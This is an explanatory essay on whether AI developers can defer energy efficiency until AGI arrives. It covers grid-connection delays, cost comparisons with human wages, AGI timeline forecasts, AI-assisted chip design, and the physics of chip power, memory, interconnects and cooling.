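Regulators have started to change the grid connection process. BloombergNEF reviewed the rules in 17 markets and found most of them too new to judge. The best evidence is for deposits and minimum bills, because of results like Ohio's. Texas has begun studying applications in batches so that one withdrawal affects fewer of the others, but this has not yet shown any benefit. Other places offer earlier connection to sites that accept interruptions or add new generation to the grid, and some American states now require data centres to supply their own power. If these rules work, waits measured in 2023 will not be a reliable guide to waits in 2028.

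On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Such measures tend to appear where opponents are already organised, so the result overstates how hard it is to build in an average county. But Arshad cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from that summer in which 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

Their complaint about bills has some support. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth on four American grids in 2025, or 38%. They also found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, which makes Texas a weaker example of growth without higher prices. The $5.1 billion that data centres did not pay is small compared with the industry's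 spending, so companies could cover it and might find that a cheap way to win consent, though a county that objects to noise or water use may refuse whatever they offer.

### A national shortage and a delay at one site

Developers facing a seven-year wait for power in Northern Virginia can still build elsewhere in the United States. They stay there for the fibre-optic networks and for quick responses to nearby users, but a training site needs neither, so its owner can build wherever power is available soonest. CSIS found 29 states on course to more than double their data-centre capacity, with projects of several gigawatts going to Louisiana and Mississippi, which had almost none. The delay for the industry as a whole therefore depends on the wait at the best sites still available.

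Moving data centres to where power is available also has limits. Spare capacity in one region is of little use in another without transmission lines between them, and CSIS sees spare capacity only in isolated pockets of the country. As developers fill those pockets, they are left with worse sites. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh already expects 50 to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year timetables their developers are counting on.

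The median wait for power plants to connect to the grid grew by about 35 months between 2005 and 2023, or about two months a year, which gives a rough idea of how fast waits can lengthen. If waits for data centres grew at the same rate and developers could not avoid the queue, those planning to double their compute every 12 months would double it about every 14 months instead. Over five years, their compute would grow just under 20-fold rather than the planned 32-fold. They would reach the planned level nearly a year late.

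## The view that efficiency can wait until AGI is reached

Delays in getting power matter much less to a developer if the sites already under construction are enough to produce AGI. Supporters of deferring efficiency go further and think the first AGI's energy use hardly matters.

In a comment on *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, Jacob Cannell's essay on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that "energy efficiency is not relevant to predicting the future of AGI." He asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. When Cannell pressed him, Kokotajlo agreed that being a billion times less efficient than the brain would be a problem, but said a thousand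 times would not. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a single mind using a thousand times that power would need 20 kilowatts (kW), and one using a billion times would need 20 GW, nearly half the world's AI capacity.

Kokotajlo had already written in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that he expected inefficient designs to succeed, because evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes almost as well. Another commenter on Cannell's essay gave the example of birds, which fly further per calorie than aeroplanes but take much longer to get from New York to London.

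Written out in full, the deferral argument runs as follows:

1. A developer can build the first AGI with the power it is able to get at the time.
2. The AGI's work will be worth more than the energy it uses.
3. People, or the AGI itself, can reduce its energy use afterwards, soon enough that little is lost by waiting.
4. Developers should therefore pursue capability first, and forecasters can ignore efficiency when they date AGI.

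Kokotajlo was writing only about forecasts, and someone can accept his view without thinking that anyone should hurry to build AGI.

### Electricity compared with wages

People usually support the second premise by comparing the cost of an AI's electricity with human pay. An AI worker drawing 10 kW would use 500 times as much power as a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost only $1 an hour. Cannell largely agrees. He estimates that about 1,000 brain-sized agents could run on about 1,000 graphics chips using 1 megawatt, or 1 kW each, and notes that human workers already cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the raw energy they use. He still thinks efficiency matters, because it largely determines when the price of a capable agent falls from, say, $20,000 a year to $1,000.

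The data centre and its chips add much more than the electricity does, however. At the price of Colossus 2, spread over four years of continuous running, they cost 77 cents an hour for every kilowatt an AI worker uses:

| Power per AI worker | Multiple of the brain's power | Electricity per hour | Data centre and chips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW | 50 | $0.10 | $0.77 |
| 10 kW | 500 | $1 | $7.70 |
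| 100 kW | 5,000 | $10 | $77 |
| 1,000 kW | 50,000 | $100 | $771 |

At 10 kW the total is under $9 an hour, still below most wages in rich countries. At 100 kW it is $87, about what an experienced professional costs, and at 1,000 kW the AI would have to do something few people can to justify its cost. An AI could therefore use up to roughly 5,000 times the brain's power and still compete with human wages. Beyond that, the cost of chips makes it more expensive than an experienced professional.

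Nobody knows where in the table an AGI would fall. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) reasons from the brain that 10¹⁴ operations per second should be more than enough. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run human-level AGI after a few years of work on the algorithms. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, for a date five years after AGI first appears. On the chips at Colossus 2, at 40% utilisation and with cooling included, the two rates would take about 150 watts and 450 kW respectively. The electricity would cost 1.5 cents an hour at the lower rate and $45 at the higher, or nearly $400 at the higher rate with hardware included.

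Harder work could also raise the power each AI worker needs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that some jobs might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments) per workday, enough to make inference energy a major bottleneck. Even if the hourly cost is low enough that buyers want AI workers, there may not be enough power to run a large number of them.

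### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

The third premise has a good precedent in language models, which have become much cheaper to run at any given level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of models from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each one on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. This favours the deferral argument, since the newest abilities became cheaper fastest.

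Part of that decline has nothing to do with energy, because competition cuts sellers' profit margins and cheaper chips do not always use less power. To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose prices should stay close to cost, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about threefold a year. They also cite an experiment that measured energy directly and found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 on unchanged hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, an AI worker that first needed 100 kW would need 10 kW after two to four years, so its labour would start out expensive and become cheap only after that time.

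A benchmark also measures only some of what a model can do, so a small model can match an older one on science questions and still be worse at other work. Efficiency could therefore improve more slowly for a full AGI than for a model that only has to reach a given test score.

Total energy use has not fallen along with the cost of a fixed capability. The cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because newer models were larger and used more computation on each problem. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. After holding the cost of running the models constant, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science test improved only about half as fast. Developers have in effect been paying for capability first and making it cheaper later, as the deferral argument recommends.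 But as Ostrovsky points out, larger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings. Anyone who expects AI's power use to fall once AGI exists has to explain why developers would not run more of it.

The precedent is also weaker than it looks because these gains came while developers were improving capability and efficiency together, and each year's savings made the next year's larger models possible. It shows that efficiency keeps improving after a capability appears, but not that developers could have reached the capability without the earlier efficiency gains.

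### AI systems that design chips and software

Supporters of deferral expect AI to do much of the later work, and in 2026 it began to do so. OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, runs trained models. Shilov (2026) reports in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the chip took nine months to develop. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI used AI in the design and halved the typical development time. OpenAI's models also improved circuits used in the finished chip, as the company described in November in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, and it is now applying the same approach to hardware from the chip maker AMD.

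AI agents have also designed smaller chips without human help. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a team of agents that turned a research paper on compressing a language model's working memory into a chip design in 80 hours. An earlier version designed a simple processor in 12 hours in December 2025, and the new one can handle tasks 80 times larger. The engineers tested the new design on a reprogrammable chip at 125 megahertz. In a manufacturing process about a decade old, it would occupy 5.7 square millimetres, less than a hundredth of the area of Jalapeño, which is about as large as a single chip can be. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated searches using general-purpose models with no special training in chips found architectures two to three times better than human-designed baselines. Some of that advantage may disappear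 in the finished circuit, because an architecture is an early stage of a chip's design.

These results make it likely that AI will speed up later efficiency work. It is less clear whether the process would be self-reinforcing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Because the chips are fixed, efficiency gains come from better software.

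Greater capability alone cannot keep progress accelerating in this model, because an AI that learns to do more kinds of research has to spread the same chips over more work. Greater efficiency alone also fails, since people still have to do the remaining tasks and eventually hold everything up. For each factor Tadepalli calculates a return. In the case of efficiency, this is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates without limit only if the returns on both factors are above one:

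**efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07**

The growth rates are logarithmic and correspond to a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency and a 2.4-fold increase in research staff each year. The return on capability is higher, at 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both returns were above one in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability.

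An AGI might be able to do every research task and still improve itself slowly because it is expensive to run. That is a serious problem for anyone counting on AGI to remove its own inefficiency within weeks. However, the case for deferring efficiency work can hold even if progress is slower. If the efficiency return were 0.9, software would still get better, though each improvement would take more effort than the last. Developers would also still be adding chips, which the model does not allow for.

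### If AGI arrives in 2027

Very short timelines are the best support for the first premise. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI as defined here, will arrive before 2028.

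Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. They then project several measures. A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement reaches the threshold in the second half of 2027, while extending companies' reports of how much AI speeds up their staff gives mid-2028.

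If AGI arrives soon, the first one will run on chips that manufacturers are already making, in buildings that are mostly finished or under construction. New power lines and chips designed from scratch today would come too late to help. Improvements in hardware efficiency would therefore have to wait, even if waiting were unwise.

These forecasts have changed a lot in a short time, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rapid takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected progress to slow further because training compute and research staff would grow more slowly. Even forecasters with very short timelines therefore take the supply of compute into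 account. The new evidence also comes mainly from one company. A delay of two or three years would leave time for both power shortages and better chips to matter.

Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown across the industry.

### If the first AGI needs more power than a developer can get

The first premise is easiest to test by considering a training run. Under the assumptions used in the Colossus 2 example, a site with 1 GW of IT power can perform roughly 8 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, about as many as 80 recent frontier training runs combined. If that is enough for AGI, the premise already holds, though a developer would also need compute for experiments before the training run.

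If AGI instead needs 10 times as much, a run of the same length would take 10 GW of IT power, or about 14 GW with cooling and losses, nearly a third of the world's AI capacity. Ostrovsky thinks training the best models could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The largest American power plant can generate only about 7 GW, so companies would probably link several sites by fibre-optic cable. The equipment would cost about $380 billion at the price of Colossus 2. One very rich company or a government might be able to afford that, but it would have to wait several years for the power.

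If AGI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as a training run that uses 1 GW of IT power, then at the same efficiency its run would need 1,000 GW. With cooling and losses, that is about 2.7 times the average electricity output of the United States, and the equipment would cost around $38 trillion. Paying turbine makers a premium would not make a run of that size possible.

The power available for one training run has roughly doubled each year. Software efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year on Tadepalli's pooled estimate, which draws on both training and inference. If both trends continue, the waits are as follows:

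| Compute needed for AGI | IT power for a 100-day run today | Wait if only power grows | Wait if software also improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁷ operations | 1 GW | None | None |
| 10 times more | 10 GW | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times more | 1,000 GW | 10 years | 4.3 years |

In the bottom row, software would contribute a 51-fold improvement over the 4.3 years, and added power a 20-fold one. Better chips would shorten the wait further. If the shortfall is large, developers therefore have to close most of it through efficiency gains before AGI arrives. The argument for deferring efficiency work holds if the first AGI roughly fits the available sites, holds with some waiting if it is 10 times too large, and fails if it is 1,000 times too large.

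Byrnes doubts the common assumption that the first AGI will barely run on the world's largest cluster. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might find a much better algorithm first and build AGI with the machines it has. Power would then hardly matter, but that would be because software had become far more efficient before AGI was reached.

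### Putting off software gains and putting off better chips

People who say that efficiency can wait may only mean that a developer should tolerate high power use. The developer would run its best models on whatever chips it has, pay for the electricity and keep making easy efficiency improvements. This is the version of the view that the wage comparison supports, as long as the developer has power to spare.

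Putting off software efficiency is a much worse idea. If a developer with a 1 GW site skipped one year of improvement at the recent rate, it would need 2.5 GW to keep up with a rival that had not. If its power supply doubled every year, reaching 2.5 GW would take about 16 months. A company can also run better software on every chip it already owns, often within weeks.

Hardware is different because a company that trains models usually buys its chips from someone else. It can reasonably choose the chips on sale today over better ones due in two years. But if chip makers also wait, that is a problem, because later improvements take a long time to arrive. Suppose an AGI began designing a more efficient chip in January 2028 and needed nine months, as Jalapeño did. If manufacturing took four months and delivery and installation another four, about the lag for recent chips, the first chips would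 start work in June 2029. If the world's stock of AI chips then doubled each year and every new chip used the new design, half of the capacity would still come from older designs in June 2030.

An AGI that finished the design in a week would bring the first date forward only to September 2028, because the factory work and installation would still take eight months. Gains that depend on smaller transistors would take longer, since they need new manufacturing equipment and often new factories. In the 17 months before June 2029, software improving at its recent rate would cut the energy for a given task by a factor of 3.7. Early savings would therefore come mostly from software, running on chips whose designers had worked on efficiency before AGI existed. Those designers had little choice, because a chip's heat limits how fast it can run.

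## The view that efficiency is what makes faster hardware possible

Chip designers tend to treat speed and energy efficiency as one problem. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot fails, so its cooling limits how much power it can use. A chip at that limit can do more operations per second only if each one takes less energy. On this view, nobody can build fast hardware first and make it efficient later, because much of its speed comes from efficiency.

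Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* calls power "the ultimate constraint". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view because it sells efficient chips, but the view predates the AI boom. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that power already limited how fast a single processor could run. Stanford engineer Horowitz (2014) wrote that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on computing performance.

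### Switching power

A chip does its arithmetic with logic gates, small circuits of transistors whose output is either a high voltage (1) or a low one (0). To change a 0 to a 1, the gate pushes electric charge onto its output wire and the transistors at the far end. Changing it back drains the charge away, and the energy ends up as heat. The chip's total power is

**P = αCV²f + VI**

- P is the power in watts.
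- α is the share of the chip's circuits that switch in an average clock cycle.
- C is the capacitance, the amount of charge needed to raise the circuits' voltage by one volt. Longer wires have more of it.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second.
- I is the leakage current, which trickles through transistors even when they are off.

The first term is switching power and the second is leakage. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, calculate a capacitance of about 64 attofarads (64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farads) for one modern transistor. At an assumed 0.7 volts, switching it once takes 64 × 0.7² ≈ 31 attojoules, or about 0.00003 picojoules (pJ). Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total takes far more energy, 0.1 to 5 pJ, because it involves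 thousands of switches and the wires between them.

A higher frequency gives each gate less time to switch. The transistors need more current to charge the same wires in that time, which takes a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, a chip that runs 10% faster uses 33% more switching power (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33) and 21% more energy per operation.

Intel's processors showed a similar pattern over several generations. The National Research Council found that, after adjusting for better manufacturing, their power consumption rose in proportion to speed^1.73. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the i486 would have been in the same manufacturing process, but it used 23 times the power, or about 4 times the energy per instruction. Voltage accounted for only part of this increase, since the Pentium 4 also had much more complicated circuits.

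### Dennard scaling and its end

For about thirty years, smaller transistors largely made up for this problem. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if designers shrank a transistor and lowered its voltage in the same proportion, it would switch faster and use much less energy. Each new generation typically shrank dimensions by a factor of 1.4. The table compares such a generation with one in which the voltage cannot fall:

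| Change in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in the same area | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Speed of each gate | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Energy per switch | 2.7 times less | 1.4 times less |
| Power with every gate at full speed | Unchanged | 2 times |
| Computation at unchanged power | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |

Leakage ended this arrangement. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get over it. Lowering the supply voltage without slowing the chip requires lowering the barrier too, and each 100-millivolt reduction in the barrier increases leakage about tenfold. Barriers had once been around 800 millivolts, high enough for designers to ignore leakage. By the mid-2000s, leakage was adding noticeably to the power consumption of new chips, and voltages almost stopped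 falling.

A designer could still fit twice as many gates on the next chip, but running them all at full speed would double its power. To avoid that, the designer could leave half the gates idle and run the rest 1.4 times as fast as before, or run all of them at about 0.7 times the old speed. The second option gives the same total throughput and leaves some room to lower the voltage.

Manufacturers mostly chose to put several slower processors on each chip. Intel had found that doubling the transistors in one processor made it only about 50% faster, whereas two processors can do twice the work if the job divides neatly between them. Unlike much ordinary software, the arithmetic of a large AI model divides this way, which is one reason AI chips could keep getting faster after improvements in single processors had slowed.

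### How cooling limits a chip's speed

The limit itself is a division:

**operations per second = watts the cooling can remove ÷ joules per operation**

A chip with 1,000 watts of cooling that uses 0.5 pJ per operation can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the H100's peak rate for 8-bit numbers. The H100 reaches that rate with 700 watts, so it uses about 0.35 pJ per operation at its peak.

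Designers can raise the limit on a chip's speed by removing more heat or by using less energy per operation, and Nvidia has done both. Its B200 chip has a power limit of 1,000 watts, and its B300 has a limit of 1,100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* cites an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts for the newer Rubin chip, up from the 1,800 Nvidia first announced. It puts AMD's competing MI455X at about 1,700 watts.

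Nvidia rates Rubin at 1.75 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations per second, 8.8 times the H100's rate. If the reported power is right, Rubin uses 3.3 times as many watts and does 2.7 times as many operations per joule. Cooling, by allowing the higher power, has therefore contributed slightly more to the increase than efficiency, which counts against the view that efficiency alone makes faster chips possible. However, a chip as fast as Rubin with the H100's efficiency would need 6,200 watts.

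The history of cooling is also a reason for caution about fixed limits. In 2011 the National Research Council described 130 watts as the physical limit for cooling a processor with air. AI chips now use many times that much power and are cooled with larger heat sinks, faster airflow and, increasingly, liquid.

A chip reaches its power limit only if the software keeps it busy. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, tested the B200 and B300 on several kinds of model. Both chips used 95 to 97% of their power limits on an image-recognition model built from a few large matrix multiplications. The B300 ran it 21% faster, with 11% more images per joule and about 8% more power, much as the formula predicts. On two older kinds of image model, which use many small operations, the B300 used only 36 to 53% of its power limit and was three to six times slower than the B200.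 Better cooling would not have sped up those models, because the chip spent much of its time waiting between operations. Immature software or delays in starting each operation probably caused the waiting, though the tests could not separate the two.

### The energy cost of moving data

Arithmetic uses a small part of a chip's energy. A chip has to fetch two numbers before it can multiply them, and fetching them often takes far more energy than the multiplication. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) recounts the classic illustration, Horowitz's figures for chips of the kind made around 2008. Reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 pJ, or 20 to 41 pJ per bit, while an arithmetic operation took a few pJ.

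Memory has improved a great deal since then. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives current values for several types of memory, some from the paper's own experiments and some scaled from older products. The table adds figures for arithmetic and on-chip wires from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), and for copper links from *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025).

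| Step | Energy per bit | Energy for one 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | – | 0.15 pJ |
| Reading memory on the chip itself | 0.1 pJ | 1.6 pJ |
| Sending data across the chip | 0.6 pJ | 10 pJ |
| Reading HBM4, the newest stacked memory | 2.2 pJ | 35 pJ |
| Reading HBM3E, the previous generation | 3 pJ | 48 pJ |
| Sending data to another chip over copper | 5 pJ | 80 pJ |
| Reading GDDR6, graphics-card memory | 7 pJ | 112 pJ |

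Fetching a number from HBM3E takes about as much energy as 320 operations. This comparison is rough because the energy figures come from different chips and manufacturing processes.

Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured a whole H100 chip and found that it used about 1 pJ per 16-bit operation on large matrix multiplications. The arithmetic accounts for 0.15 pJ, which leaves around 85% of the energy for moving data, control circuits and leakage. When the chip could reuse little of the data it fetched, as when a model generates text for only a few users at once, the energy per operation rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

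### Matrix units and narrow numbers

Designers save most of this energy by using each number many times after fetching it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, suits this well. Multiplying two square tables of n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, so each number takes part in n operations on average. If the chip fetches 16-bit numbers from HBM3E at 48 pJ each, the cost per operation depends on the size of the tables:

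- With n = 10, fetching adds 4.8 pJ to each operation, far more than the arithmetic.
- With n = 1,000, it adds 0.048 pJ, about a third of the arithmetic.

This is why AI chips contain matrix units, blocks of circuitry that multiply whole tables of numbers at once. Inside them, numbers travel only a short distance from one multiplier to the next instead of returning to memory after each step. A single instruction also starts many operations, so the energy used to read and decode it is spread across them. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that the advantage shrinks when the work doesn't fit the shapes the unit is built for, or when the chip has to fetch outside data more often.

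Using narrower numbers saves energy in two ways. An 8-bit number has half as many bits to store and move as a 16-bit one. It also needs a much smaller multiplier, because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Rubin's published rates show how far Nvidia has taken this approach. The energy column assumes the chip uses its reported 2,300 watts in every format, which probably overstates the energy used by the wider ones.

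| Number format | Peak operations per second | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.07 pJ |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 0.13 pJ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.58 pJ |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 18 pJ |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 70 pJ |

Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so narrower numbers explain only part of the difference. Nvidia has also given much more of the chip to narrow formats than to wide ones, which has hurt some scientific users. The B300 can do about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 37 trillion on the B200. When Zand and colleagues ran a physics program that needs 64-bit numbers, its main calculation was 16 times slower on the B300.

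AI developers can use lower-precision numbers because careful rounding usually changes a model's output little. A 4-bit operation is still less precise than a 16-bit one, so part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from doing less exact work. Lower-precision circuits can sometimes save energy without this loss. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) describes a method that combines 16-bit matrix operations to reproduce 32-bit multiplication. On Nvidia's GB200, it drew more power than the chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits but finished in less than half the time. For large matrices, it did about 40% more work per joule.

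### Stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor. An HBM stack has thousands of data connections, compared with 4 to 16 for an ordinary memory chip, according to *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Vertical wires carry the data down through the stack, so it does not have to cross a circuit board.

Rubin can read 19.2 terabytes (154 trillion bits) a second from its memory. At HBM4's 2.2 pJ per bit, this takes about 340 watts, or 15% of the chip's reported power. The same traffic would take about 1,075 watts with GDDR6. At the energy per bit in Horowitz's figures, it would take 3,100 to 6,200 watts, more than the entire chip uses now. A processor as fast as Rubin would be of little use if its memory needed that much cooling.

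Adiletta and colleagues cite earlier work that found 74% of HBM's energy goes to moving data inside the stack when a processor reads long runs of data. They propose smaller stacks with shorter wires, which by their model would use 1.45 pJ per bit instead of 3.44, at about 1.8 times the price per gigabyte. Nobody has built such a stack, but the proposal shows that buyers may have to give up memory capacity for efficiency.

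Memory is limited by space as well as energy. Stacks have to sit along the edge of the processor, and Wu and colleagues point out that manufacturing equipment cannot print a chip longer than about 33 millimetres. Each HBM3E stack takes up about 11 millimetres and two edges are free for memory, so a single chip has room for at most six stacks, however much power is available. Designers make room for more by joining several chips in one package.

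### Dense racks and optical links

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so it runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* considers a chip that exchanges 14.4 trillion bits a second with its neighbours. At 5 pJ per bit, roughly what simple copper cables use, the links draw 72 watts per chip. At 20 pJ per bit they draw 288 watts, which the chip can't use for computation.

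Copper is efficient only over short distances, because a longer wire loses more of the signal. Designers therefore pack the chips that communicate most into a single cabinet, or rack. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 of them. Packing chips this closely saves energy on communication but concentrates the heat, which makes cooling harder.

Optical links send data as light, and the energy they use hardly changes with distance inside a data centre. In a model of slow, 8-gigabit links, *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025) finds that light uses less energy than copper beyond 15.1 millimetres. That distance depends heavily on the assumptions, since a real link also needs circuits that convert signals and correct errors. Putting the optical parts in the same package as the processor shortens the electrical path. *VCSEL-based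 CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) adds that very fast optical channels need electronics that use a lot of power, so a larger number of slower channels can use less energy. Copper is still competitive. Nvidia's newest racks use it to connect their 72 chips, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports.

Another way to reduce the energy used by links between chips is to make each chip much larger. Cerebras, an American chip company, uses a whole silicon wafer as one processor. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) measured 2.74 times less energy per byte for sending data 161 millimetres across such a wafer than for sending it between chips made by Groq. The measured advantage over an H100 system was more than 34,000-fold, which is far too large to come from the wires alone and probably includes the energy used to keep the H100s' much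 larger communication system running during a small transfer. However, wafer-sized chips store little data for their size, and Adiletta and colleagues report that four are needed to hold a medium-sized language model.

### Rack power and liquid cooling

Nvidia's Blackwell racks, which hold the generation of chips at Colossus 2, use up to about 120 kilowatts (kW). Hashrate Index, a trade publication, lists the Vera Rubin rack at about 230 kW at full speed and 190 kW in an energy-saving mode. At full speed, one Vera Rubin rack uses as much power as about 190 average American homes. The racks planned for 2027 could use up to 600 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025).

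Air can't easily remove 230 kW of heat from a rack. If the air warms by 10°C as it passes through, the rack needs about 19 cubic metres of it every second. If water warms by the same amount, 5.5 litres a second is enough. Pumping that water takes much less energy than blowing that much air, and the water can pass through metal plates pressed directly against the chips.

Liquid cooling also leaves more of a site's power for computing. According to Nvidia, sites with Blackwell racks, which still use air to cool about 20% of their equipment, draw around 1.25 watts for each watt of computing equipment. With Vera Rubin, which uses only liquid cooling, the figure falls to 1.1. A site with a 100 MW connection could therefore run 91 MW of equipment instead of 80, a gain of 14% without any change to the chips.

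Some of that improvement comes from cooling with warm water. Vera Rubin accepts water at 45°C. The water can release its heat to the outside air without refrigeration whenever the air is cooler, as it is nearly all year in most places. A system that needs cold water has to run compressors in warm weather, and these draw power from the same grid connection as the chips.

### Experiments with power limits

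Operators can set a chip's maximum power in software, which makes it possible to test how speed depends on power. For *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), researchers at a German supercomputing centre in Erlangen did this with Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI300X. They trained three image models and trained and ran a small language model, Llama 3 8B, each time on four chips in one server. They raised the limit from 200 to 700 watts in steps of 100, and went up to 750 on the MI300X. The table gives the tokens each chip handled per second when running the finished language model:

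| Power limit | H100 | H200 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 W | 781 | 572 | 961* |
| 300 W | 1,473 | 1,255 | 1,145* |
| 400 W | 1,833 | 1,804 | 1,400 |
| 500 W | 2,028 | 2,064 | 1,617 |
| 600 W | 2,155 | 2,290 | 1,759 |
| 700 W | 2,191 | 2,418 | 1,824 |
| 750 W | – | – | 1,850 |

*The MI300X did not obey limits below 400 watts and drew more power than the setting allowed.

On the H100, going from 200 to 400 watts more than doubled the output, while the next 300 watts added only 20%. In language model training, the H100's speed rose 2.6-fold between 200 and 400 watts, from 9,699 to 24,853 tokens a second, but only 22% between 400 and 700 watts.

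The H100 did the most work per joule at 300 watts in three of the five tests and at 400 watts in the other two. The H200's best setting was 400 watts for most tests and 500 watts for training the language model. Below these settings, the chip's fixed power use is spread over too little work. Above them, the rising voltage makes each operation use more energy, as the switching formula predicts. The MI300X was the least efficient, but its efficiency fell less at high power. Its results reflect AMD's software, which sometimes took 15 minutes to start a training run, as much as the chip itself.

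Memory speed also made a large difference. The H100 and H200 have the same processor, but the H200 in these tests could read its memory twice as fast. Raising the power limit from 300 to 700 watts sped up training of one of the image models by only 13% on the H100, but by 93% on the H200. Memory speed was probably limiting the H100, so giving its processor more power helped little.

### Using more chips at lower speed

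The cooling limit applies to each chip, not to total computation, so a designer could avoid it by using more chips and running each one more slowly. If voltage falls in proportion to frequency, two chips at 80% speed do 60% more work than one at full speed and use only 2% more switching power. Huawei takes a related approach in its largest systems, linking many more chips to make up for their lower efficiency.

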